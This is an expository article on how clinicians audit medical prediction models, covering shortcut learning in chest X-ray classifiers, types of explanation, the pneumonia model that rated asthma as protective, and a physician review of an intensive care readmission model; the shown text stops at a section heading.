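# Clinicians as auditors of medical machine learning models: what interpretability shows them and what it misses

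## What a clinical audit of a model is, and what the auditor is shown

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that takes in data about a patient, such as blood results or an X-ray, and estimates, for example, the probability that the patient has a fracture or will die in hospital. Most current models come from machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the rules to the records of past patients instead of developers writing them. The fitted rules can be medically wrong even when the model's test score is good. An audit is a systematic search for such faults. The auditor is often a clinician, who knows the disease and the hospital but may know little about machine learning.

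Earlier medical software was easier to audit because its developers chose its rules. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes a program for reading mammograms that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998. Its developers programmed it to look for two patterns, clusters of at least three bright spots and groups of lines radiating from one point, and a radiologist could read that list and dispute it. A machine learning model has no such list. Its developers collect thousands of past cases, each labeled with the diagnosis or outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the predictions fit the labels. The developers then test the model on cases they held back from training.

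That test measures only agreement with the labels. Past records contain signs of disease but also traces of how a hospital works, such as which scanner it uses, which patients it sends where, and what the staff had done before the image was taken. A feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease is a shortcut. If the held-back cases come from the same records, the shortcut works there too, and a model that uses it scores well.

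### The chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is plainly visible on the next X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that other researchers had trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films from 30,805 patients. The collection's labels came from the text of radiology reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody had checked the labels image by image. The films labelled positive for pneumothorax include some taken after treatment.

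The usual score for such a model is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Suppose a model gives two sick patients risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients risks of 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the model ranks three correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the risks, so halving all four would not change it.

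The model had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, about what its original developers had published. A radiologist reviewed the films it had got wrong and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. She then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four in five of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been diagnosed and treated. The model performed worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

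The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 could mean that the model relies on the drain, but doctors may also put drains into the larger collapses, which would be easier to see anyway. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) makes the second explanation less likely. It reports that, in two separate X-ray collections, models gave a higher probability of pneumothorax whenever a drain was present, even on films labelled as having no pneumothorax.

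The standard remedy for scores that depend on local habits is external validation, which means testing a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) reprints an example, a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Across ten outside groups of patients, its AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.984, and the share of healthy eyes it correctly passed ranged from 73 to 92 per cent. Testing at one site would not have shown that spread. But external validation catches a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new site. A model that recognises collapsed lungs by the drains used to treat them can still score well elsewhere, because hospitals everywhere use those drains. Finding that shortcut required someone to look at the model's errors and know what the tube was for.

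### Four kinds of explanation

The radiologist in that case studied the model's mistakes without examining its internal workings. Auditors can also use explanations, which are outputs intended to show a person what a model's predictions depend on. Four kinds appear repeatedly in medical audits.

A glass-box model needs no separate explanation because a person can read its full workings, typically as a set of curves that show how the predicted risk rises or falls with each input, such as age. For other models, auditors rely on post hoc explanations, which are computed after training. A saliency map colours an image to mark the regions that most affected the prediction. A SHAP value is the share of one prediction that the method attributes to one input, such as the part of a patient's predicted risk attributed to a blood test. A counterfactual image is a realistic altered version of an image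 that changes the model's prediction, so the auditor can compare the two to see what differs.

Glass-box curves, and often SHAP values, are in log-odds rather than probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A risk of 20 per cent has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and log-odds of about −1.39; a risk of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0. Many risk models use this scale because it lets them add up the contributions of the inputs. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds for any patient, but it raises a risk of 20 per cent to 33 per cent and a risk of 2 per cent to just under 4 per cent. An auditor who doesn't know this will misjudge how much a bump in a curve matters.

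### Judging a model and treating a patient

Explanations can help an auditor examine a model or help a clinician make a decision about a patient, and people often confuse these two purposes, for which the same heatmap may be used. An auditor wants to know what the model relies on across many patients, can take days to find out, and usually has the true diagnoses to compare with the predictions. A clinician who receives a prediction during a shift has to make a decision about one patient before the outcome is known.

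Oakden-Rayner, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam argue, in an article reprinted in Oakden-Rayner's *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), that current explanations can help greatly with developing and auditing models but are rarely informative about an individual decision. Oakden-Rayner adds that, in several studies, explanations made clinical users less likely to recognise a bad prediction. This could happen when a saliency map highlights the upper left chest of a patient who has both a collapsed lung and a drain there. The map doesn't show whether the model relied on the lung or the drain, and a doctor who expects it to rely on the lung will assume that it did. Melissa McCradden observes in the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024) that clinicians typically take a heatmap for an explanation all the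 same. An auditor can investigate whether the model relies on the drain by comparing a hundred films with drains and a hundred without.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept the point for images but dispute it for health records. They argue that a glucose level, unlike a pixel, has meaning on its own, so a doctor who learns that glucose and body mass index drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense for the patient. They also note that a clinician who keeps seeing odd reasons at the bedside can report them and so reveal a fault in the model as a whole. This seems right, and it means that the two uses can support each other. But a sensible-looking reason is still not evidence that the prediction is correct. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* notes that a plausible explanation can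 accompany a biased or unsafe model, and considers debugging the most defensible use of explanations.

### Who can audit, and with what access

Liu and colleagues divide auditors into developers, who can change the model, and users, who cannot change it but control the circumstances in which it runs. It also helps to distinguish individual clinicians from hospitals among the users, and to treat regulators as a separate group.

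| Auditor | What they can usually examine | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, code, training data, earlier test results | The model, its cutoff for raising an alarm, its stated purpose |
| Clinician | Predictions for their own patients, and any explanations that come with the product | Whether to act on a prediction; whether to report an error |
| Hospital | Predictions on local test cases, local outcomes, the developer's documents | Which patients it applies the model to, how closely staff check it, whether to keep it |
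| Regulator | The application for approval, the statement of intended use, reports of errors | Whether the developer may market the model, and for what |

A white box audit requires access to the model's code and weights, which outsiders rarely get because developers guard their intellectual property. In a black box audit, the auditor submits new cases, usually through a web portal, and receives the predictions. Liu and colleagues hold that this yields most of the same benefit, which is true of searching for errors but less true of explaining them. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit of 20 methods for detecting shortcuts and tests the 13 that need only embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model condenses each image. The other seven need the model's internals, hand-picked examples of a concept, or the training of a further model. A portal that returns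 only a probability does not supply the embeddings that the 13 tested methods need.

Documents can fill part of the gap. A datasheet records how the developers collected and labelled their data, and an auditor who reads that the data include few patients over 90 can start by checking how the model performs on that group. The training data themselves are of limited use to the auditor, since a deep learning model can make almost no errors on the cases it learned from and still fail on new ones.

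Nobody has settled who should audit medical models. The work requires clinical and computational skills that medical schools do not teach together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that imaging practices appoint a responsible radiologist to audit the systems they use, though Liu and colleagues concede that clinicians with the right training are rare. In *Clinical deployment environments*, Harris, Bonnici and colleagues (2022) expect hospitals to need a specialist department for algorithms, much as they have a pharmacy for medicines.

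### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues propose an audit procedure adapted from a framework by Raji and colleagues for organisations that audit their own AI systems. The procedure defines errors more broadly than usual, to include correct outputs that rest on a flawed decision process, because the flaw makes later errors likely. For example, a model makes an error if it correctly identifies a pneumothorax by detecting the chest drain. Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays in the emergency department.

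The auditor begins with scoping, which means writing down what the model is for and what it should achieve. The hip model should find fractures near the top of the thigh bone, and the hospital hopes that patients will reach surgery sooner. Even this first step requires clinical judgement, because the auditor must also name the outcomes so severe that they should never happen.

Next, the auditor maps the path of a patient through the clinic, notes where the model could go wrong and what would follow, and ranks the risks. For the hip model, the auditor scored each risk from 1 to 4 for both severity and frequency. A frequency score of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. Engineers normally also score how easily staff would detect the failure, but the auditor left this out because most of these failures were hard for staff to detect. The resulting number is only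 for ranking the risks and does not measure safety. This step depends heavily on people who know the ward, because the harm done by a missed fracture depends on who looks at the film afterwards.

The auditor then collects the material: test data, datasheets, earlier evaluations, any saliency maps and, if possible, the model.

Testing is the core of the procedure, and it has three parts. In exploratory error analysis, a clinician reads through the false alarms and missed cases, looking for common features. In the hip audit, patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, turned up too often among the errors. The auditor therefore labelled every such hip in the data and found an error rate of 50 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent overall. In subgroup testing, the auditor checks the model on groups that there was already reason to worry about. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues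 had earlier done this for the hip model, which caught 98.1 per cent of all fractures but 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones. In adversarial testing, the auditor deliberately changes an input or gathers unusually hard cases to see how the model behaves at its worst.

All three parts are limited by what the auditor thinks to look for. Liu and colleagues treat subgroup results as leads that need confirmation in a larger sample, since small groups and many comparisons produce false alarms. It is harder to guard against missing a group that nobody thought to check. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that checks on recorded attributes such as age and sex miss any weakness that comes from image qualities not recorded in clinical logs. Automatic grouping can help. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple clustering algorithm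 to sort the pneumothorax films by the model's internal features, and 84 per cent of the films in the low-error group had drains, against 17 per cent in the high-error group. The same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays, and even where it works, a person still has to recognise what the films in a group have in common.

In the reflection step, the auditor decides what to do. A developer can retrain the model or move the cutoff at which it raises an alarm. The audit of the hip model found that it caught a smaller share of fractures at the cutoff its developers had fixed in advance, according to The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022). A hospital can add human checks, keep certain patients away from the model or withdraw it. For the hip model, the proposal was to monitor patients with deformed thigh bones and to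 exclude them if the fault proved real. Excluding them is a clinical and ethical choice as much as a technical one, because it can leave one group of patients with worse care. The audit is followed by a summary report, which developers and users should share, and a date for the next audit.

The procedure is supported by argument and one full worked example. Oakden-Rayner carried out that example on a model she had helped to develop, with access to the test data, the saliency maps, the design documents and the model itself. Few hospital clinicians would start with that knowledge and access. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier uses of the risk-ranking technique in health care raised doubts about whether its results are complete and whether a second team would reproduce them.

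## The pneumonia risk model that rated asthma as protective

The best-known fault in a medical prediction model was found without a formal audit, because one of several competing models happened to be readable. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the project's clinicians would accept a death rate of about 1 per cent among patients a model labelled low risk.

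The team had the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11 per cent of whom had died. Clinicians picked 46 inputs, such as age, other illnesses, breathing rate and blood tests. The team fitted its models to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

One of the models was a rule learner, a program that searches the data for rules of the form "if a patient has these features, the risk is low". One rule labelled patients low risk if they were under 23 and the oxygen pressure in their blood was above 47.5. One version of the program treated a death among the low-risk patients as an error 30 times as serious as a high-risk label for someone who survived. It labelled 1,521 test patients low risk, and 15 of them had died.

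On one of the project's datasets, the program also produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. Ambrosino and colleagues do not mention it. The story comes from Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural network and has told it several times. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), he recalls that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern in the data was probably real.

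### Why asthma looked protective

According to the doctors, people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care, and this works so well that they die at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. Death rates in hospital records depend on both the illness and the treatment, so a model fitted to those records estimates the risk for patients who receive the usual treatment. The project needed an estimate of the risk for patients who went home without it.

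Ambrosino and colleagues had data only on hospital patients, and they stated that any model learned from these data assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma, whose low death rate depends on the care that the model might lead doctors to withhold. The team planned to test its chosen model on a second study that included patients treated at home.

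The explanation was an informed guess, since Caruana's accounts give no figures for how much sooner or more intensively the hospitals treated patients with asthma. Another explanation is possible because the data cover only hospital patients. If doctors admit people with asthma even when their pneumonia is mild, but send other mild cases home, the asthma patients in the records will be less ill on average and will die less often even if everyone receives the same care. Under either explanation, the low death rate is not evidence that patients with asthma are safe at home.

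### Why the team withheld the neural network

The neural network was the most accurate model in the project. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a single weight. On the 14,199 patients its AUC was about 0.02 higher. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports these figures and explains why the team did not use the network on patients. If the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the more accurate network had almost certainly found it too.

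The team could have fixed that one fault by removing the asthma input, retraining the network without the asthma patients, or relabelling them all as deaths. But nobody could tell what else the network had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

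How much accuracy the team gave up depends on the measure. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the 14,199 patients by measuring how many of the patients predicted to survive had died. This is close to what a doctor deciding on admission needs to know. When the models predicted survival for between 10 and 60 per cent of patients, their error rates were all within 1 per cent of each other. The team therefore lost very little accuracy by being cautious on this dataset, but the choice would have been harder on the one where the network led by 0.09.

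### A readable model with competitive accuracy

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients two decades later, with the same split into training and test groups. They used a glass-box model of this form:

log-odds = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b₀ is a starting value, the same for every patient, and xᵢ is the patient's value for input i, such as an age of 82. Each fᵢ is a curve that converts one input into an amount of risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs that act together. The model adds these amounts to b₀ to get the patient's log-odds of dying. If there are no pairs and every curve is a straight line, the model is logistic regression. Statisticians developed additive models with flexible curves in the 1980s. Caruana's group made them more accurate by building the curves from small decision trees and adding the pairs. The current version is the explainable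 boosting machine.

Training starts with flat curves. The program takes one input, say age, and looks for a split, such as under and over 67, that reduces the model's remaining errors. It raises the age curve slightly on one side of the split and lowers it on the other, then does the same for the next input, cycling through all the inputs many times. The finished curves consist of many small steps, so they can bend or jump wherever the data do. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), a study that applies the method to satellite images, explains that training one curve at a time helps to separate the effects of inputs that vary together.

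The program then freezes the single-input curves and looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error. The 46 inputs form 1,035 possible pairs, of which Caruana and colleagues kept ten, so the model had 56 terms. They repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients. The error bars on each curve show how much it varied between these runs, and they are wide where there are few patients.

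To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads on the vertical axis how much it adds to the log-odds. The program shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. Values where the curve is above zero raise the predicted risk, and those where it is below zero lower it. Pairs of inputs appear as heatmaps, with one input on each axis.

The 2015 paper also reports a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. That model had 3,956 inputs and was trained on 195,901 patients and tested on 100,823. The AUCs were as follows:

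| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (decision trees added in sequence) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model was the best or nearly the best on both tasks, though on pneumonia it beat logistic regression by only 0.014. The comparison included no neural network, but Caruana wrote in 2017 that the readable model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. He limited the claim to inputs people have defined, such as blood tests. In a talk the same year, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, he said that additive models do not match deep networks on raw images or sound.

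A model can also be too large for a doctor to read in full. A doctor can look through the pneumonia model's 56 graphs, but the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues therefore examined its predictions for three patients and showed the six terms that added most to each patient's risk.

### What the curves showed that the old rules had not

The new model again gave patients with asthma a lower risk. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s project had not noticed. In his 2017 accounts, Caruana also lists heart disease. He suspects that these patients, like those with asthma, get lower risk scores because they already see doctors regularly, seek help sooner and receive more aggressive care.

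In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted additive models to the same data and measured these effects. The odds of death were 20 per cent lower with asthma, 18 per cent lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30 per cent lower with chest pain. The rule learner had missed the chest pain effect, the largest of the three. Lengerich and colleagues also found that the effects hardly depended on the type of model. This supports Caruana's belief that the old neural network had learned them too, although nobody ever looked inside it.

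The 2015 paper calls the chest pain input "history of chest pain", which suggests a patient with a heart condition who is used to seeing doctors. Cooper and colleagues, who describe the original variables, list it as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing in that pneumonia itself can cause. It might still bring patients to hospital sooner, but a history of regular medical care would no longer be the obvious reason. The two papers also disagree about whether the blood pressure input is systolic or diastolic. A doctor reading a mislabelled curve may find a convincing but wrong explanation for it.

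Other curves reflected how hospitals had recorded the data. The database stored both normal and missing heart rates as zero, so 91 per cent of patients had a recorded rate of zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data supported the curve in that range. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look well.

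The age curve rose suddenly at 67 and at 86, and fell above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which changes people's insurance and activity. They have no good explanation for the second. They attribute the fall above 100 mainly to chance, because the data contained few patients that old and the error bars were wide.

Whether any of these patterns is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under current care should keep the asthma effect, because it makes the forecast more accurate. The same effect is dangerous in a model that helps decide who needs a hospital bed.

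### One patient before and after the edit

Caruana and colleagues propose repairing the model by either deleting the asthma term, which sets it to zero for everyone, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The example below follows an invented patient, a 45-year-old man with asthma and mild pneumonia. The starting value and the age term come from the 2015 paper. The asthma term is the natural logarithm of 0.8, which corresponds to the 20 per cent reduction in odds that Lengerich and colleagues found. For simplicity, this term is zero for patients without asthma. The remaining values are invented.

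| Term | Added to the log-odds | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value b₀ | −2.20 | Published |
| Age 45 | −0.27 | Published |
| Asthma | −0.22 | Calculated from a published figure |
| Breathing rate | −0.15 | Invented |
| Blood urea nitrogen | −0.20 | Invented |
| All other curves and pairs | −0.56 | Invented |
| Total | −3.60 | |

The formula 1/(1 + e^−total) converts the total into a probability, here 2.7 per cent. Without the asthma term, the total is −3.38 and the risk is 3.3 per cent. If the editor instead decides that asthma should raise the log-odds by 0.22, the total is −3.16 and the risk is 4.1 per cent. Suppose the hospital recommends home treatment below 3 per cent, which is also an invented figure. This man would go home under the original model but be admitted under either edited version, although the edits change his estimated risk by only a percentage point or so.

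### What the curve cannot tell the editor

The model does not show whether −0.22, zero or +0.22 is the right value for this decision. *Neural Additive Models* (2020), which builds similar curves from neural networks, explains that the curves show exactly how the model makes its predictions, but not why it learned those curves or what would happen if a doctor intervened. Someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma and what happens without that treatment has to choose the value.

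In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) set the pneumonia model's asthma term to zero, so the model now treats asthma as neutral. A machine learning researcher made the edits during a video call with a physician, using GAM Changer, a program the team had built that lets a user reshape curves on the screen. They call the asthma edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk, and they say that further experiments are needed to decide. Like +0.22, zero is not a measured value. It is a compromise for an editor who trusts the direction of the correction but does not know its size.

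The usual test score can't settle the question either. The test patients with asthma received the same early and intensive care as the training patients, so a model that correctly describes their risk at home will predict their recorded outcomes less well. The same group also edited the age curve, raising the risk for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients, because the physician feared that the model would lead to very old people being denied care. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, and the edited model wrongly flagged two survivors among the 28 patients affected, but those two errors don't show that the edit was wrong.

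Better evidence would have to come from patients with asthma who were treated less intensively. Caruana notes that withholding care to create such data would be unethical. Records of patients whom doctors chose to treat at home would help, but doctors send home those who seem likely to recover, so these records would also be biased.

### Where a deleted effect can remain

Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data, because other inputs carry some of the same information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 4 per cent of the rest. Without asthma as an input, the model will assign part of its effect to wheezing, roughly 0.36 × −0.22, or −0.08. It would then underestimate the risk for wheezing patients without asthma, and the auditor would have no asthma curve to raise suspicion. Caruana recommends keeping the suspect input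 during training, so that its own curve absorbs the effect, and editing that curve afterwards.

This works only to the extent that training has assigned the effect to the right curve. When two inputs often occur together, many ways of dividing the effect between them give almost the same predictions. The model might give −0.12 to asthma and −0.10 to wheezing (again invented numbers), and deleting the asthma term would then leave nearly half of the effect in place for patients who have both. The pneumonia data clearly contain overlapping inputs, since Cooper and colleagues list one that counts how many of ten diseases a patient has, including asthma. Changing the asthma term does not change the curve for that count.

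An input's effect can also move between its own curve and a pair that includes it. Caruana's group reduces this problem by fitting the single curves first, so that the pairs contain only what is left over. Caruana also warns that an edit can appear to succeed when the effect has only moved to another term, which he calls cheating. His group acknowledged in its 2015 paper that adding or removing inputs and retraining would change the remaining curves. A flat asthma graph is therefore not enough, and an auditor should compare the total predicted risk of patients with asthma with that of similar patients without it, before and after the edit.

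When a user selects part of a curve in GAM Changer, the program lists the other inputs on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else. Most of the patients over 100 were women, for example, so an edit to that part of the age curve would affect women more. The user can see from the list which inputs overlap, but still has to decide what to do about them. The program also records every edit and lets the user undo it, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't stop a careless or dishonest user from making a model worse.

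### Checking the explanation against treatment records

The weakest part of the asthma story was the lack of direct evidence about treatment. Lengerich and colleagues supplied such evidence for some similar patterns. They fitted additive models to three sets of intensive care records, collected over several decades at one hospital, the most recent of which also included patients' treatments. High creatinine in the blood is a sign of failing kidneys, so the risk of death should rise with it. In the most recent records, the risk peaked at moderately high levels, between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and then fell. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. Sodium followed a similar pattern, with the risk falling above 150 mEq/L, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes.

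This is much better support than a plausible story told after the fact, because the treatment changes near the point where the curve turns, but it is not proof. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing cause would take prospective studies, and that some of the apparent jumps may come from ranges with few patients. They also suggest that if treatment brings the sickest patients' risk below that of moderately ill patients, the moderately ill might benefit from the same treatment, so a dip in the curve can indicate a shortcoming in care as well as a danger in the model.

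They also automated part of the search. One test checks whether a jump in a curve fits the data better than a straight slope. Another checks for places where a rising curve starts to fall, since a peak in the middle of a risk curve often comes from treatment, while a dip there usually marks the healthy range. Neither test could have found the asthma problem, because a yes-or-no input has only two values and so has no slope that could change direction. The only clue is that asthma lowers the predicted risk when a doctor would expect it to raise it.

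Work published in 2026 extends the method but still requires that judgement. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) modifies the training procedure and gives it a mathematical basis for statistical inference, which should help readers tell real features of a curve from chance. But the asthma effect was a real pattern in the data, so even perfect error bars would not have marked it as a fault. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) applies editing to earthquake engineering, where the editors adjusted curves for inputs whose physical effects they understood. Doctors seldom know as firmly what the curve should look like for an untreated patient. Later teams have nevertheless asked doctors, and more recently language models, to read the curves of medical models one by one.

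## A team of doctors reviews an intensive care readmission model

Staff at University Hospital Münster in Germany reviewed a model that estimates whether a patient leaving intensive care will have to return within three days. Patients who return tend to do worse, so a reliable estimate could lead doctors to delay a discharge. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) report that two senior physicians and the model's developer read all 85 of its components in four hours and removed 18. The model is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up curves as the pneumonia model does.

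### Making the model small enough to read

The hospital's records covered 15,589 stays in four intensive care units between 2006 and 2019. After 891 of those stays (5.7 per cent), the patient went back to intensive or intermediate care, or died, within three days. The developers chose three days partly because the doctors in these units said it would include the conditions they could act on before discharge.

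The developers started from 169 variables, such as heart rate, blood tests and drugs. An explainable boosting machine can't take in a series of measurements over time, so they summarised each series by its median, minimum, maximum, spread and trend, each over three periods before discharge. One blood test became 15 inputs, and the model had 1,423 inputs in all, each with its own curve. That was too many curves for anyone to read carefully, so the developers had a program select 80 by how much they contributed to the predictions, and then add five pairs of inputs.

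This selection limited what the doctors could find. The patient's sex and the place they were admitted from were available as inputs, but neither was included in the final model. The doctors looked for components that would reproduce unfair differences in care and found none. But a model without a curve for sex can still treat men and women differently through blood values that differ between them. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that automatic selection may have dropped inputs the doctors needed to detect a problem.

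### Three minutes for each curve

One of the physicians worked in the intensive care units and the other was responsible for the department's data systems. Before looking at the curves, the team agreed on four problems that could justify removing a component from the model. They then reviewed the components one at a time, using a graph of each that showed its curve with error bars and a histogram of how many patients had each value. The three discussed each curve until they agreed on what it showed, compared it with the four problems, and decided whether any was serious enough to remove the component.

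| Problem | Components with it | Components removed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |
| Comes from the way the hospital produced the data | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Cannot be interpreted | 17 | 10 |

Of the 85 components, 33 had at least one problem, and some had more than one. The team did not want to remove them all, so they decided to remove a component only if the problem was clear and affected a range of values with many patients in it. Fifteen components with known problems therefore stayed in the model. The team also kept the age curve, although it has a peak at 60 with no obvious explanation.

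The three reviewers made every decision together, so the study has no separate votes to show how often they disagreed. Hegselmann and colleagues call their own rule vague and expect other reviewers would often decide differently.

### What the team removed

The best-supported removals were the five curves for partial thromboplastin time, the number of seconds a blood sample takes to clot in a standard test. One curve showed a lower risk for patients whose longest clotting time in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. From the histograms, the team concluded that this dip came from the way the hospital had tested heart surgery patients before changing its measuring procedure in 2019, not from a protective effect of slow clotting. The team removed all five curves because they would not hold for future patients, a problem nobody had raised before the review.

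The largest component in the model paired age with the spread of the base excess, a measure of whether the blood is too acidic or too alkaline. The component assigned a high risk to patients over 71.5 years old whose base excess had varied widely over three days. It assigned a slightly raised risk to patients between 59.5 and 71.5 whose base excess had varied little, and a lower risk to younger patients however much theirs had varied. The team could read this from the heatmap but could not work out what it implied for a patient, so they removed the component. They removed the other four pairs for the same reason.

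A third example shows why a review needs careful documentation. Haematocrit is the share of blood volume made up of red cells, and doctors expect risk to rise as it falls. One haematocrit curve raised the risk for values between about 25 and 28.5 per cent but lowered it for values just below that range. Hegselmann and colleagues present this curve as excluded by the team, but mark it as kept in their full list of components. The same discrepancy affects a curve for carbon dioxide in the blood. A hospital that wanted to use the model would have to ask which account is right.

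The list also shows that the team deleted the curve for the spread of the base excess over three days but kept the curve for its spread over one day, along with three other base excess curves. The developers then used the remaining curves without retraining the model. Part of an effect that the doctors meant to remove may still influence the prediction through related curves, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

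### What an area of 0.119 means

When an outcome is rare, the AUC can make a model look more useful than it is. Hegselmann and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who return, and recall is the share of returning patients whom the model flags. Flagging more patients raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, while random guessing scores about 0.057, the share of patients who return here. The reviewed model scored 0.119, about twice the score for guessing.

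If 57 of 1,000 patients leaving intensive care will return, the model has to flag about 257 patients to catch half of them, because its precision at that level is 11.1 per cent. About 228 of those alarms are false. To catch four in five, it has to flag about 556 patients, more than half of everyone leaving. The AUC of 0.680 sounds better because it depends on the share of patients who don't return that the model wrongly flags, and 228 is only about a quarter of those 943 patients. A ward that has to find beds for the flagged patients will care more about the number of false alarms.

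The scores of the different versions, and of models that nobody inspected, were as follows:

| Model | Area under the precision-recall curve | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 single curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| 80 selected curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| 80 curves and five pairs, as the team saw it | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| 67 curves, after the review | 0.119 | 0.680 |
| Gradient boosting (black box, 1,423 inputs) | 0.123 | 0.665 |
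| Recurrent neural network (black box, raw time series) | 0.095 | 0.594 |
| Logistic regression, 130 inputs | 0.092 | 0.587 |
| SAPS II, a standard score of how ill a patient is | 0.084 | 0.607 |

The reviewed model did about as well as the best black box. Hegselmann and colleagues write that the inspection improved performance, but this is true only in comparison with the version that included the five pairs. Adding those pairs had lowered both scores, and leaving them out would have given a precision-recall area of 0.130 and an AUC of 0.681. Compared with that model, the doctors' removal of 13 single curves lowered the precision-recall area by 0.011 and left the AUC almost unchanged. Scores varied by about 0.02 between the five time periods the developers used to estimate uncertainty, so these differences are too small to establish whether the removals helped or hurt. Cutting the model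 from 1,423 curves to 80 lowered the precision-recall area more than anything the doctors did.

The developers also tested the approach on 19,108 stays at a hospital in Boston, where a model with the same inputs as the reviewed one reached an area of 0.221 and an AUC of 0.760. They call this external validation, but they retrained the model on the Boston data. The result therefore shows that the method works at a second hospital, but not how the Münster curves would perform there, and the doctors had not reviewed the new curves.

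### What the doctors found hard

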